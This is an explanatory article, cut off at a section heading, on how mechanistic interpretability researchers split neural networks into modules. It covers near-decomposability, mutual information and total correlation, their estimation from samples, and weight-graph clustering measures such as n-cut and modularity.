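# Criteria for splitting neural networks into modules in mechanistic interpretability

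## What does it mean to split a neural network into modules?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to reverse engineer neural networks by working out, from the numbers inside a trained network, what procedure it follows to turn inputs into outputs. Nobody writes that procedure down, because training produces it by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs are good enough. The resulting network comes with no list of parts, so researchers have to decide where one part ends and the next begins. A module is a part that they can study largely on its own, because it depends little on the rest of the network or exchanges little information with it.

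Splitting the network into parts is the first of three steps in reverse engineering, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes it. The next two are describing what each part does and checking whether the descriptions hold up. If a supposed part contains half of one mechanism and a bit of another, no short description of it will be true. The checks will then show that something is wrong, but probably not where the boundary should have been.

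Researchers split neural networks into modules because whole networks are too large to study at once. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) wanted "simpler parts that we can study in relative isolation" even for a tiny language model with four layers and 67 million parameters (the weights and other numbers that training sets). Relative isolation is the more demanding requirement. If twenty parts all affect one another, a researcher has to track 190 pairwise interactions, plus any among three or more parts. Splitting the network saves work only if most of those interactions are weak enough to ignore.

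How far to decompose a network is a separate question. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but has shifted over the past year towards work likely to help safety now or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

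### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

An artificial neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function f. Its output is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). One common choice of f, the ReLU, outputs zero when the total is negative and leaves positive totals unchanged. The neuron's output on a given input is called its activation. Neurons that operate in parallel form a layer, and their activations form a vector, so a layer of 1,000 neurons maps each input to a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. These vectors hold a great deal of information about what a model is computing, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that people cannot interpret them as raw lists of numbers.

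Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps one vector for each token's position. Each layer contains several attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information between positions. The MLP is a block of neurons that processes each position separately.

Each attention or MLP block adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, and every later block reads from that sum. If the stream at some position enters a layer as x, the attention heads read x and add their output a, the MLP reads x + a and adds its output m, and the next layer receives x + a + m. A head in the second layer can therefore affect an MLP in the thirtieth without a dedicated connection between them.

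A direction in one of these activation spaces can involve every neuron in the layer a little, because how far an activation vector extends along it is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. A subspace is a set of directions treated together, and it need not line up with individual neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French, that the network represents, often as a direction.

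A space with n dimensions can have at most n mutually orthogonal directions. Superposition is the representation of more than n features in such a space, using directions that are not all orthogonal. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. These features interfere with one another. When one is active at strength 1, a reading along either of the other two directions gives −0.5 instead of 0. A network can tolerate this interference if the features rarely occur together, and in this example a ReLU turns the −0.5 into 0.

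Researchers also change activations to find out what they do. Ablation removes a part's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. Activation patching replaces a part's activation with the one it takes on another input. For example, a researcher might run a model on "The Colosseum is in the city of" but replace one attention head's activation with the one it takes on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that head carries information that the answer depends on.

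### Near-decomposability

The idea that a complex system becomes manageable when its parts interact weakly is much older than deep learning. Simon (1962) made this idea precise in *The Architecture of Complexity* and named it near-decomposability. His example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

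For example, suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each. Each degree of difference between two cubicles moves their temperatures toward each other by 1 degree per hour if they are in the same room, and by 0.01 degrees per hour if they are in different rooms. Subtracting the equations for the two cubicles in one room shows that the gap between them shrinks at a rate of 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.01 = 2.02 per hour, regardless of the temperatures in the other room, so it halves about every 21 minutes. The gap between the two rooms' average temperatures shrinks at a rate of 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 per hour, so it takes about 17 hours to halve.

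Simon described such systems with two propositions. In the short run, each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others. In the long run, its behaviour depends on the others only "in an aggregate way", which here means through the other rooms' average temperatures. Once each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the entire building. Interpretability researchers hope for roughly the same from a good split, where a lot happens inside each module but the other modules need only a short summary of it.

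The heat flows also form a matrix, with an entry for each pair of cubicles. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large entries all fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside them is below some small number ε. The analyst chooses ε, and different choices can yield different modules from the same matrix. In chemistry, Simon noted, a threshold just below the strength of a covalent bond divides matter into molecules. A lower threshold would keep some molecules joined to their neighbours. Simon had to loosen his definition to accommodate consumption, which has strong links to nearly every sector of the economy, whereas most industries trade heavily with only a few others. The residual stream poses a similar problem because every transformer block reads from it and writes to it.

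Simon's mathematics carries over to neural networks less neatly than his picture does. His propositions concern systems that settle over time, whereas a transformer makes a single pass through a fixed stack of layers for each token, so it has no obvious short run or long run. Nonlinearity is a further problem. A small weight can matter a lot if it multiplies a large activation, or if it tips a ReLU from zero to a positive output. Weak connections are therefore only some evidence of weak influence.

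### What can researchers split?

The most direct way to split a network is to assign each neuron to exactly one module. Ablating a module then means silencing its neurons. The results are easy to inspect because the neurons are already part of the network.

Researchers can also divide the activation space into subspaces. Suppose two neurons have activations p + q and p − q, where p depends only on an object's shape and q only on its position. Silencing either neuron damages the information about both shape and position. The activation vector is p times the direction (1, 1) plus q times the direction (1, −1). Because these directions are at right angles, removing the component along (1, 1) erases the information about shape and leaves the information about position intact. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that researchers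 have often conflated the claim that individual neurons are not specialised with the claim that a network's computation is not modular. In this example, the computation is modular even though the individual neurons are not specialised.

Both of these options divide activations, which are the intermediate results of a computation, but the weights carry out the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore split the parameters, writing a network's full set of weights as a sum of vectors called parameter components. They start from the observation that a network does not appear to use all its parameters on every input. For instance, when a ReLU neuron outputs zero, the weights leading out of it multiply zero and have no effect. On this view, a good component is a group of weights that the network tends to use together.

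### Are neurons and heads the natural parts?

Neurons, heads and layers are the architectural parts of a transformer, but training doesn't guarantee that they do separate jobs. Training rewards good outputs, and a computation spread over five heads can produce the same outputs as one in a single head. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the components they recovered from attention layers typically spanned several heads. Whole layers are even less promising as modules, since one layer can take part in many unrelated computations at once.

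The usual objection to using neurons as modules is polysemanticity, which means that single neurons tend to respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition became the leading explanation, which led much of the field to switch from neurons to directions identified by a second, specially trained model.

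Cammarata challenged that consensus in the autumn of 2026 with *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic image model, and blames architectural problems and weak tools instead. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main job. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentage depends on the threshold for counting weak activations and on what one regards as a single thing.

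A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), reports firmer numbers from a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. This suggests that the model's predictions on any one input depend mostly on a small minority of its neurons. The weakest activations belong to different neurons on different inputs, though, so the result doesn't show that most neurons could be removed altogether. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model could also predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, and a vague description is often enough to reach that accuracy.

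So the case against neurons is weaker than it seemed a few years ago, at least for their strongest activations, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. But a neuron with one clear function is still not the kind of module that makes a large model easier to study. Such a model has far too many neurons to study one at a time, and knowing what each does doesn't show which of them belong together. Goodfire, the company behind both of these neuron studies, is also where most of the work on parameter components by Bushnaq and colleagues took place, which suggests that even one firm hasn't settled on the right parts.

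### Four families of criteria

To choose between splits, researchers need a rule for what makes one good. The rules in use fall into four families.

- Weight-based criteria look for strong weights inside modules and weak ones across them, which is Simon's matrix applied to a network's connections.
- Statistical criteria look for low dependence between the activations of different modules over many inputs, as measured for example by total correlation, which is zero exactly when the modules are independent.
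- Interventional criteria ask for independent effects, ideally a double dissociation, in which removing part A harms only function A while removing part B harms only function B.
- Parameter-based criteria look for a short description: a set of simple parameter components of which only a few are necessary to explain what the network does on any one input.

Statistical and weight-based criteria can disagree. For example, two parts of a network that receive the same input may be active at the same time without ever passing anything to each other. A statistical criterion will tend to put them in the same module, while a weight-based criterion will keep them separate.

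Every criterion scores a particular partition, which assigns each unit, or each dimension of a space, to exactly one module. A network therefore has no modularity score until someone proposes a partition or a procedure for finding one. Ten neurons can be partitioned in 115,975 ways and twenty in more than 51 trillion, so in practice researchers use an algorithm to search a small fraction of the partitions and report the best one it finds. A poor score may mean that the network has no good split, or only that the search missed it. Putting the whole network into one module can give a perfect score, because no connections then run between modules. Any usable criterion has to rule out this trivial partition, either by fixing the number of modules or by penalizing their size.

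Saha and colleagues show how much the choice of partition matters. They trained a recurrent network (one that processes its input step by step and feeds its own state back in) on 11 cognitive tasks, then looked for parts that served one task and not another. In the pair they tested, one task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other was to report which of two overlapping stimuli was stronger. They scored each split with an index of double dissociation, which is higher when ablations harm the intended task and lower when they harm the other. Sorting neurons by how much their activity varied in each task scored 0.00, and an optimised search for a better assignment of neurons reached only 0.08. Allowing a rotation of the activation space raised the score to 0.37, and allowing more general linear maps, which need not keep directions at right angles, raised it to 0.47.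 Some increase is expected because each wider family of splits contains the narrower ones. But the kind of network and the pair of tasks were the same throughout, and someone who tested only groups of neurons would have concluded that the network had no modules for these tasks.

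## What do mutual information and total correlation measure?

A statistical criterion scores a partition by how much the activations in different modules depend on one another, and information theory provides a way to measure that dependence. When an input is drawn at random from a dataset and run through the network, each unit's output is a random variable. All the randomness comes from the choice of input, so everything below describes a network together with a dataset. For example, the same two neurons could be strongly dependent on each other when the network processes French prose and nearly independent when it processes computer code.

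### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable X with finitely many values is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of the value x. It measures, in bits, how uncertain the value of X is. A unit that is on for half of all inputs has an entropy of 1 bit, one that is on for a tenth of inputs has 0.47 bits, and one that is always on has 0 bits. The joint entropy H(X, Y) applies the same formula to pairs of values. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) = H(X, Y) − H(Y) is the average uncertainty about X once Y is known.

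Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y).

Mutual information is symmetric and never negative, and it equals zero only when X and Y are independent. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger point out in *Estimating Mutual Information* that the ordinary correlation coefficient lacks this last property. For example, suppose X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y = X². Their correlation is 0, but X determines Y, so their mutual information equals Y's entropy, 0.92 bits.

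Conditional mutual information measures the dependence that is left between X and Y once a third variable Z is known:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) + H(Y | Z) − H(X, Y | Z).

If X and Y both copy a fair coin flip Z, their mutual information is 1 bit, but their conditional mutual information given Z is 0 bits. Conditioning can therefore remove dependence that comes from a common input. It can also make independent variables dependent, as an example below shows.

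### Total correlation

A partition usually involves more than two variables. Watanabe introduced total correlation to handle any number of them in *Information Theoretical Analysis of Multivariate Correlation* (1960). It is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy:

TC(X₁, …, Xₙ) = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ).

For two variables this is just mutual information. Studeny and Vejnarova (1998), in *The multiinformation function as a tool for measuring stochastic dependence*, gave the same quantity its other name and defined it as a divergence:

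TC = Σ p(x₁, …, xₙ) log₂ [ p(x₁, …, xₙ) / (p(x₁) × … × p(xₙ)) ].

The numerator is the joint distribution. The denominator is the product of the marginals (the distributions of the single variables), which is what the joint distribution would be if all the variables were independent. The two definitions agree because the logarithm of the ratio splits into a sum, in which each −log₂ p(xᵢ) averages to H(Xᵢ) and log₂ p(x₁, …, xₙ) averages to minus the joint entropy. Total correlation is therefore the number of extra bits per input needed to compress each unit's activations separately rather than together.

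Conditional mutual information can also be written in terms of total correlations. For single variables, I(X; Y | Z) = TC(X, Y, Z) − TC(X, Z) − TC(Y, Z), which follows from expanding each term into entropies.

*Measures of correlation and mixtures of product measures* (Austin, 2018) collects several properties of total correlation that matter for networks. Total correlation equals the mutual information between X₂ and X₁, plus that between X₃ and the pair (X₁, X₂), and so on. None of these terms is negative, so adding a unit never lowers the total. Processing each unit separately never raises it, so if a researcher records only whether each neuron is on or off, the total correlation of those binary values is at most that of the full activations.

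### Dependence inside and between modules

Suppose a partition assigns the units to modules M₁, …, Mₖ, and let H(Mⱼ) be the joint entropy of all the units in module j. Start from the definition of total correlation, then subtract and add the sum of the module entropies:

TC(all units) = Σᵢ H(Xᵢ) − H(all units)

= [Σᵢ H(Xᵢ) − Σⱼ H(Mⱼ)] + [Σⱼ H(Mⱼ) − H(all units)].

Sorting the units in the first bracket by module turns it into one term per module, namely the entropies of that module's units minus their joint entropy. This is the total correlation inside the module. The second bracket treats each whole module as one variable, so it is the between-module total correlation. The result is a grouping identity:

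total correlation of all units = sum of the total correlations inside modules + between-module total correlation.

The left-hand side doesn't depend on the partition, so a partition of the units that minimises the dependence between modules also maximises the dependence within them.

For example, in a network of four binary units, units 1 and 2 might both copy a fair random bit a, while units 3 and 4 both copy an independent fair bit b. Each unit has an entropy of 1 bit, so the individual entropies sum to 4 bits, but the joint entropy is only 2 bits because a and b determine all four units. The total correlation is the difference, 2 bits. The partition determines how much of it falls within modules and how much between them.

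| Partition | Inside modules | Between modules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| {1} and {2, 3, 4} | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| four separate units | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| one module with all four | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The first row shows the right split. In the second row, each module contains one copy of a and one copy of b, so either module determines the other completely.

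Kraskov, Stögbauer and colleagues built a clustering algorithm on this identity in *Hierarchical Clustering Based on Mutual Information*. Every object starts as its own cluster. The algorithm merges the two closest clusters, treats the result as a single variable, recomputes its mutual information with the other clusters and repeats. Merging clusters A and B replaces H(A) + H(B) with H(A, B), which moves I(A; B) bits from the between-module term to the within-module term.

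### Dependence that no pair of units shows

Clustering units by the mutual information between each pair can miss dependence entirely. For example, let x and y be independent fair bits and let z = x XOR y, which is 1 when x and y differ and 0 when they match. The possible values of (x, y, z) are (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), each with probability 1/4.

Any two of these variables take all four pairs of values equally often, so every pairwise mutual information is 0. But any two determine the third, so the joint entropy is only 2 bits. The separate entropies add up to 3 bits, so the total correlation is 1 bit. The documentation of dit, a software library for information theory, gives the same example, with a total correlation of 1.0 for the three variables and 0.0 for a pair. The example also shows how conditioning can create dependence. I(x; y) is 0, but once z is known, x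 determines y, so I(x; y | z) is 1 bit.

Merging clusters step by step doesn't fully solve the problem. If there is a fourth unit w that is independent of the other three, all six pairwise mutual information values are 0, so they give the algorithm no basis for merging x with y rather than with w. If it merges x and y first, the next comparison shows that the pair has 1 bit of mutual information with z, but if it merges x and w first, no later merge can separate them.

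Total correlation detects this kind of dependence but gives it little weight in large groups. Twenty units that all copy one coin flip have a total correlation of 20 − 1 = 19 bits. Now take twenty units that are random except that the number of ones is always even. Nineteen are free and together determine the last, so the total correlation is 20 − 19 = 1 bit. A related measure, dual total correlation, subtracts from the joint entropy the uncertainty that each variable retains when all the others are known. Austin's formulas for it reverse the ranking, giving 1 bit for the copies and 19 bits for the units with an even number of ones. Both rankings are valid. Total correlation is higher for the copies because it measures how much of the units' output is repetition, and a single rule that binds twenty units creates very little repetition.

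### Why does a single module always score zero?

The last row of the table is the trivial partition, which puts all units in one module and scores as well as the right split. With one module, the formula reduces to H(all units) − H(all units), which is zero for any network. Merging modules never raises the score, because it removes the mutual information between them, which cannot be negative. In a real network, almost everything depends on everything else at least slightly, so the single module will usually score better than every other partition.

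Fixing the number of modules rules this out but favors lopsided splits. The mutual information between one binary unit and 99 others is at most 1 bit, because a unit can't share more information than its own entropy. Dividing the same 100 units into two groups of 50 that share 2 bits scores worse, even if those groups are far more useful to study. Researchers can fix the sizes as well, but then they have to know them in advance.

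Another option is to add a penalty for size, such as λ times the sum of the squared module sizes, but the activations don't determine what λ should be. In the copied-bits example, the right split then scores 0 + 8λ and the single module 0 + 16λ, so any positive λ makes the right split better. Four separate units score 2 + 4λ, which is lower than 8λ once λ exceeds 0.5, so a penalty that large separates units that carry identical information.

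An alternative is to normalise the score by dividing it by another quantity. *Info-Clustering* (Chan, Al-Bashabsheh and colleagues, 2016) notes that clustering by plain total correlation yields only the trivial cluster, because the measure never falls as variables are added. The paper excludes the single-module partition and divides the between-module total correlation by the number of modules minus one. Its reason is that information common to all k modules appears in every module's entropy, so the sum counts it k − 1 extra times. If three units copy the same bit, the between-module total correlation is 1 bit when they are split into two modules and 2 bits when they are split into three. After the division, both scores are 1 bit.

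Chan and colleagues then give a group of variables the score of its lowest-scoring partition under this rule, and define clusters as the largest groups that score above a threshold. In the copied-bits example, all four units together score 0, because the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} share no information with each other, while each pair scores 1 bit. Those two pairs are the clusters at any threshold from 0 up to 1 bit. The XOR triple scores 0.5 bits, so it is a cluster at thresholds below that, even though no two of its variables share information. Raising the threshold breaks clusters into smaller ones, which produces a hierarchy without fixing the number of modules in advance. Someone who wants a single partition still has to choose the threshold, much as Simon's analyst had to choose ε.

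Kraskov and colleagues addressed a different effect of size, that large clusters tend to share more information with everything simply because they contain more. A thousand shared bits is a lot for two objects of a thousand bits each, but very little for two objects of a million bits each. They therefore divide the mutual information by the joint entropy. This step was essential when they clustered 34 mammals by mitochondrial DNA, since merged clusters have longer sequences, which tend to share more information even when the animals aren't closely related.

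For continuous variables they divide by the number of dimensions, because the entropy of a continuous variable depends on how finely one measures it. Huang and Hahn (2025) adopted this rule for language models in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*. Their method, neighbor distance minimization, merges two subspaces when their mutual information divided by their combined dimension exceeds a threshold. They call the dimension "a very rough estimate of entropy", because a subspace whose activations barely vary counts as much as one of the same dimension whose activations vary a lot.

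### Continuous activations, Gaussians and rotations

Real activations are continuous, so sums over values become integrals over a density p(x). The differential entropy is h(X) = −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx. Unlike discrete entropy, it can be negative, and rescaling the variable changes it. If we divide an m-dimensional space into small cubes with sides of length δ, the discrete entropy of the cube that X falls into is approximately h(X) − m log₂ δ, which grows without limit as the cubes shrink. The δ terms cancel in the mutual information of X and Y, because the dimensions of X and Y add up to the dimension of the pair, so mutual information usually converges to a finite value. It also stays the same under any smooth, invertible transformation of X alone or Y alone.

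Two Gaussian variables with correlation r have a mutual information of exactly −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits. This is about 0.07 bits for r = 0.3, 0.32 for r = 0.6, 1.2 for r = 0.9 and 2.8 for r = 0.99. For more than two Gaussians, the total correlation is −½ log₂ det R, where R is the matrix of their correlations. Three variables that all correlate at 0.9 have a total correlation of about 2.6 bits. The formula is quick to compute even for large modules, but on other distributions it measures only linear dependence and would give 0 for the earlier pair X and X².

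Rotating activation space leaves the joint entropy unchanged, because it moves the density around without stretching or squeezing it, so the average of log p stays the same. More generally, multiplying X by an invertible matrix A adds log₂ |det A| to its differential entropy, and for a rotation that determinant is 1. The entropies of the parts do change, because a rotation changes which combinations of neurons each part contains.

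The earlier example of two neurons with activations p + q and p − q shows the effect. Let p and q be independent Gaussians with variances 19 and 1. Each neuron has a variance of 20, and their covariance is 19 − 1 = 18, so their correlation is 18/20 = 0.9 and their mutual information is about 1.2 bits. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees gives the coordinates √2 p and √2 q, which are independent, so their mutual information is 0 bits. The rotation leaves the joint entropy unchanged but lowers the sum of the two separate entropies by about 1.2 bits.

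When modules are groups of neurons, the total correlation of all units is fixed and a partition only divides it up. When a search can also rotate the space, the total correlation of the coordinates can change, but the joint entropy stays fixed. The between-module total correlation equals the sum of the module entropies minus the joint entropy, so minimising it means finding the rotation that minimises the sum of the module entropies. Huang and Hahn give this as one justification of their method.

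### Estimating dependence from samples

These formulas assume known probabilities, but in practice researchers have to estimate them from N samples of activations. The simplest method is binning, which divides each unit's range into intervals, counts the samples in each combination of intervals and treats the fractions as probabilities. With too few samples, the estimate shows dependence that isn't there, because random unevenness in the counts looks like structure. For two independent units with 10 bins each, the false mutual information is about 9 × 9 / (2N) nats. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) That is about 0.06 bits with 1,000 samples and 0.6 bits with 100.

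Binning is impractical for all but the smallest modules. Ten units with 10 bins each give 10 billion cells. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain recordings, because the number of possible response patterns grows exponentially with the number of neurons (Lynn 2026, *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*). Lynn's estimator handles recordings of 100 to 10,000 neurons by assuming conditional independence. That assumption is reasonable for measuring how much neurons convey about a stimulus, but less useful for measuring how strongly groups of neurons depend on one another.

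Nearest-neighbour methods avoid bins. Where samples lie close together the density must be high, and a concentrated distribution has low entropy. The Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator turns this into a formula. For each sample i, find its k-th nearest neighbour and let ε(i) be twice the distance to it. A region of width ε(i) around the sample contains roughly k/N of the probability, and dividing that by the region's volume gives the local density. Averaging over samples in d dimensions gives, in nats,

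Ĥ = ψ(N) − ψ(k) + log c + (d/N) Σᵢ log ε(i),

where c is a constant for the shape of the region and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers.

One could estimate H(X), H(Y) and H(X, Y) this way and combine them. But the k-th neighbour is farther away in the joint space than in X or Y alone, so the three estimates have different errors that don't cancel. The KSG estimator, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, uses one distance for all three. For each sample it finds the distance to the k-th neighbour in the joint space, taking the larger of the X distance and the Y distance as the distance between two samples. It then counts how many other samples lie closer than that in X alone (n_x) and in Y alone (n_y). The estimate is

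Î(X; Y) = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)].

If X and Y are independent, many samples that are close in X are far apart in Y, so the counts are high and the estimate is near zero. If they are strongly dependent, samples that are close in one are close in the other, and the counts are low.

When Kraskov and colleagues tested independent variables, their estimates were zero to within statistical error, which was typically 0.001 to 0.0001 nats. They conjectured that this holds in general but did not prove it. This property is useful for finding modules, where the main question is often whether variables are independent. Kraskov and colleagues recommend k between 2 and 4 for measuring dependence and a much larger k for testing independence.

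Gao, Oh and Viswanath (2016), in *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators*, later proved that KSG estimates converge to the true value as the number of samples grows, but convergence can be very slow in high dimensions. According to *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019), the known bound on the bias shrinks like N^(−1/(d_X + d_Y)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the bound takes 4 times as many samples for two single neurons, and about a million times as many for two 10-dimensional subspaces. Actual errors may fall faster, since this is an upper bound, but it gives little assurance that estimates are accurate for subspaces with dozens of dimensions.

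A unit that outputs exactly the same number on many inputs causes a separate problem. A ReLU neuron, for example, may output 0 on most inputs, so many samples have a neighbour at distance zero. The estimator takes the log of that distance, which makes the entropy estimate minus infinity. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), an astronomy paper, notes that this answer is reasonable, because a distribution with probability concentrated on single points has a differential entropy of minus infinity. The usual fix is to add a little noise to break the ties. Kraskov and colleagues found that noise of about 10⁻¹⁰ was enough for their mutual information estimates.

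Neural estimators train a second network, the critic, to tell real pairs (x, y) from shuffled pairs in which x and y come from different inputs. The easier the two kinds of pairs are to tell apart, the more strongly x and y depend on each other. In one common version, the critic assigns a score T to each pair, and the mutual information in nats is at least the average of T over real pairs minus the logarithm of the average of e^T over shuffled pairs. Training raises this lower bound. A few shuffled pairs with high scores can dominate the second average, which makes large values of mutual information hard to estimate.

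*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) examines when such estimates are reliable. Common approaches fail when there are no more samples than dimensions. Neural estimators can still be reliable in that case if the dependence between X and Y has a low-dimensional structure, for example if two 500-dimensional modules share only a few underlying factors. The paper adds consistency checks, bias correction and confidence intervals, which typical neural estimators lack. Two modules that share little may well have this low-dimensional structure, but the estimate alone is not enough to confirm it.

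### Infinite mutual information in deterministic networks

More samples don't help if the true value is infinite, as it often is for continuous activations. Suppose one neuron's activation X is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a second neuron outputs Y = X. If we sort their values into 2 equal bins, their mutual information is 1 bit. With 4 bins it is 2 bits, and with 1,024 it is 10. Each time we halve the bin width, we add another bit, without limit, because X determines Y exactly. Austin defines the total correlation of general variables as the least upper bound of the total correlations found by sorting their values into finitely many bins, and allows it to be infinite for this reason.

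The dependence between modules can be infinite even when no neuron is an exact copy of another. Let u and v be independent Gaussians with equal variance, and let three neurons output u, v and u + v. The mutual information is 0 bits between u and v, and only 0.5 bits between u + v and each of the other two. But any two of the neurons determine the third exactly, so every split of the three into modules has infinite dependence between modules. This is the XOR example in continuous form. A trained network is deterministic given its input, so we should expect relationships like this whenever a few continuous factors in the input drive a larger number of neurons.

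A language model's activations on a finite dataset take finitely many values, so the mutual information between two modules is finite, but it can still be useless. Suppose the dataset has a million distinct, equally likely inputs, and each module produces a different activation vector for every input. The input, and therefore the other module's activations, can then be determined from either module's activations, so the mutual information is log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9 bits whatever the modules compute.

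Researchers can get a finite and more informative number by binning the values or adding noise, but the number depends on how much this limits precision. If Y is a Gaussian X plus independent Gaussian noise, and X has 100 times the variance of the noise, they share 3.3 bits. With 10,000 times the variance, they share 6.6 bits. An estimator can also impose a limit. In the KSG formula, n_x + 1 and n_y + 1 are never smaller than k, so the estimate can't exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k). For two identical continuous neurons and k = 3, it gives 8.6 bits from 1,000 samples and 18.6 bits from a million. Estimates for two candidate splits are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of samples and the same precision.

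## Can neurons be grouped by their weights or by how they fire together?

Dependence between large modules is hard to estimate, so most searches for modules in trained networks have scored pairs of neurons instead. Researchers treat the network as a graph of neurons, score each edge by how strongly its two neurons are related, and look for groups with strong edges inside them and weak edges between them. The scores can come from the weights or from the neurons' activity, and this choice greatly affects which groups researchers find.

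### Cutting up the weight graph

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) grouped neurons using only the weights. They represented the network as a graph with edges only between neurons in adjacent layers, where each edge's strength is the absolute value of the weight between the two neurons. In convolutional image networks, each node is a channel, a set of neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the image.

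They scored each partition by its normalised cut, or n-cut. For each module, one adds up the edges that leave it and divides by its volume, the sum of all edge weights attached to its neurons (an edge inside the module counts twice, once for each end). The n-cut is the sum of these ratios:

n-cut = Σⱼ W(Mⱼ, rest) / vol(Mⱼ).

Dividing n-cut by the number of modules k gives the probability that a randomly chosen edge leads out of its module. To choose the edge, we pick a module at random, then pick one of the edge ends attached to it with probability proportional to the edge's weight.

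Newman's modularity score, Q, instead compares each module with what chance would produce:

Q = Σⱼ (eⱼ − vⱼ²).

Here eⱼ is the share of the network's total edge weight that lies inside module j, and vⱼ is the module's share of the total volume. If edge ends paired up at random, a share vⱼ² of the weight would fall inside module j, so Q is positive when the modules together hold more weight than random pairing would give them.

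For example, suppose neurons a₁ and b₁ feed neurons a₂ and b₂. The weights from a₁ to a₂ and from b₁ to b₂ are 0.9, and the two crossing weights are 0.1.

| Partition | n-cut | Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {a₁, a₂} and {b₁, b₂} | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| {a₁, b₂} and {b₁, a₂} | 1.8 | −0.4 |
| {a₁} and the other three | 1.33 | −0.125 |
| one module per layer | 2 | −0.5 |
| one module with all four | 0 | 0 |

Among the splits into two, the first row does best on both scores. The n-cut penalises lopsided splits because a module with one neuron always contributes 1, the maximum. Like between-module total correlation, it still gives the trivial partition a perfect score, so Filan and colleagues fixed the number of modules, k, at 12. Q gives the trivial partition 0, a worse score than the right split gets, so maximising Q can also determine the number of modules.

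Finding the partition with the lowest n-cut is computationally intractable for large graphs, so they approximated it with spectral clustering. This method computes k eigenvectors of a matrix built from the edge weights and gives each neuron k coordinates, one from each eigenvector. If the graph had k disconnected pieces, one could choose these eigenvectors so that all neurons in a piece had the same coordinates. When the pieces are only weakly connected, neurons in the same piece have similar coordinates, so an ordinary clustering algorithm can find the groups.

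A network can also get a low n-cut because a few of its weights are much larger than the rest. To control for this, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer and compared the trained network with the shuffled versions. They trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), then pruned away 90% of the weights. With k set to 10, all ten networks had a lower n-cut than all 320 of their shuffled versions, but the difference was small. The average n-cut was 7.14 for the trained networks and 7.40 for the shuffled ones, so the chance that an edge leads out of its module was 71% instead of 74%. Training with dropout, which randomly silences neurons during training, lowered this chance to 67%.

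These networks are therefore more clusterable than chance but far from nearly decomposable. With only two modules, none of the networks trained on MNIST or a similar dataset of clothing images was significantly more clusterable than its shuffled versions. Larger networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, were more clusterable than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled versions. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) reports similar entanglement using another measure, the share of squared weight that stays inside clusters. In an image classifier split into two clusters, this share was 0.6, compared with the 0.5 expected from a random split.

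Filan and colleagues also tested whether clusters form when a task has separable parts. They trained networks on images of two digits side by side. In one version of the task, both digits were the same and the network had to name the digit. In the other, the digits were independent and the network had to add them modulo 10. Adding requires processing both halves of the image, which the network could do in parallel. Networks trained to add were more clusterable relative to their shuffled versions, but their n-cuts weren't lower, so this is only modest evidence that weight clusters follow the structure of the task.

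### Do the clusters have functions?

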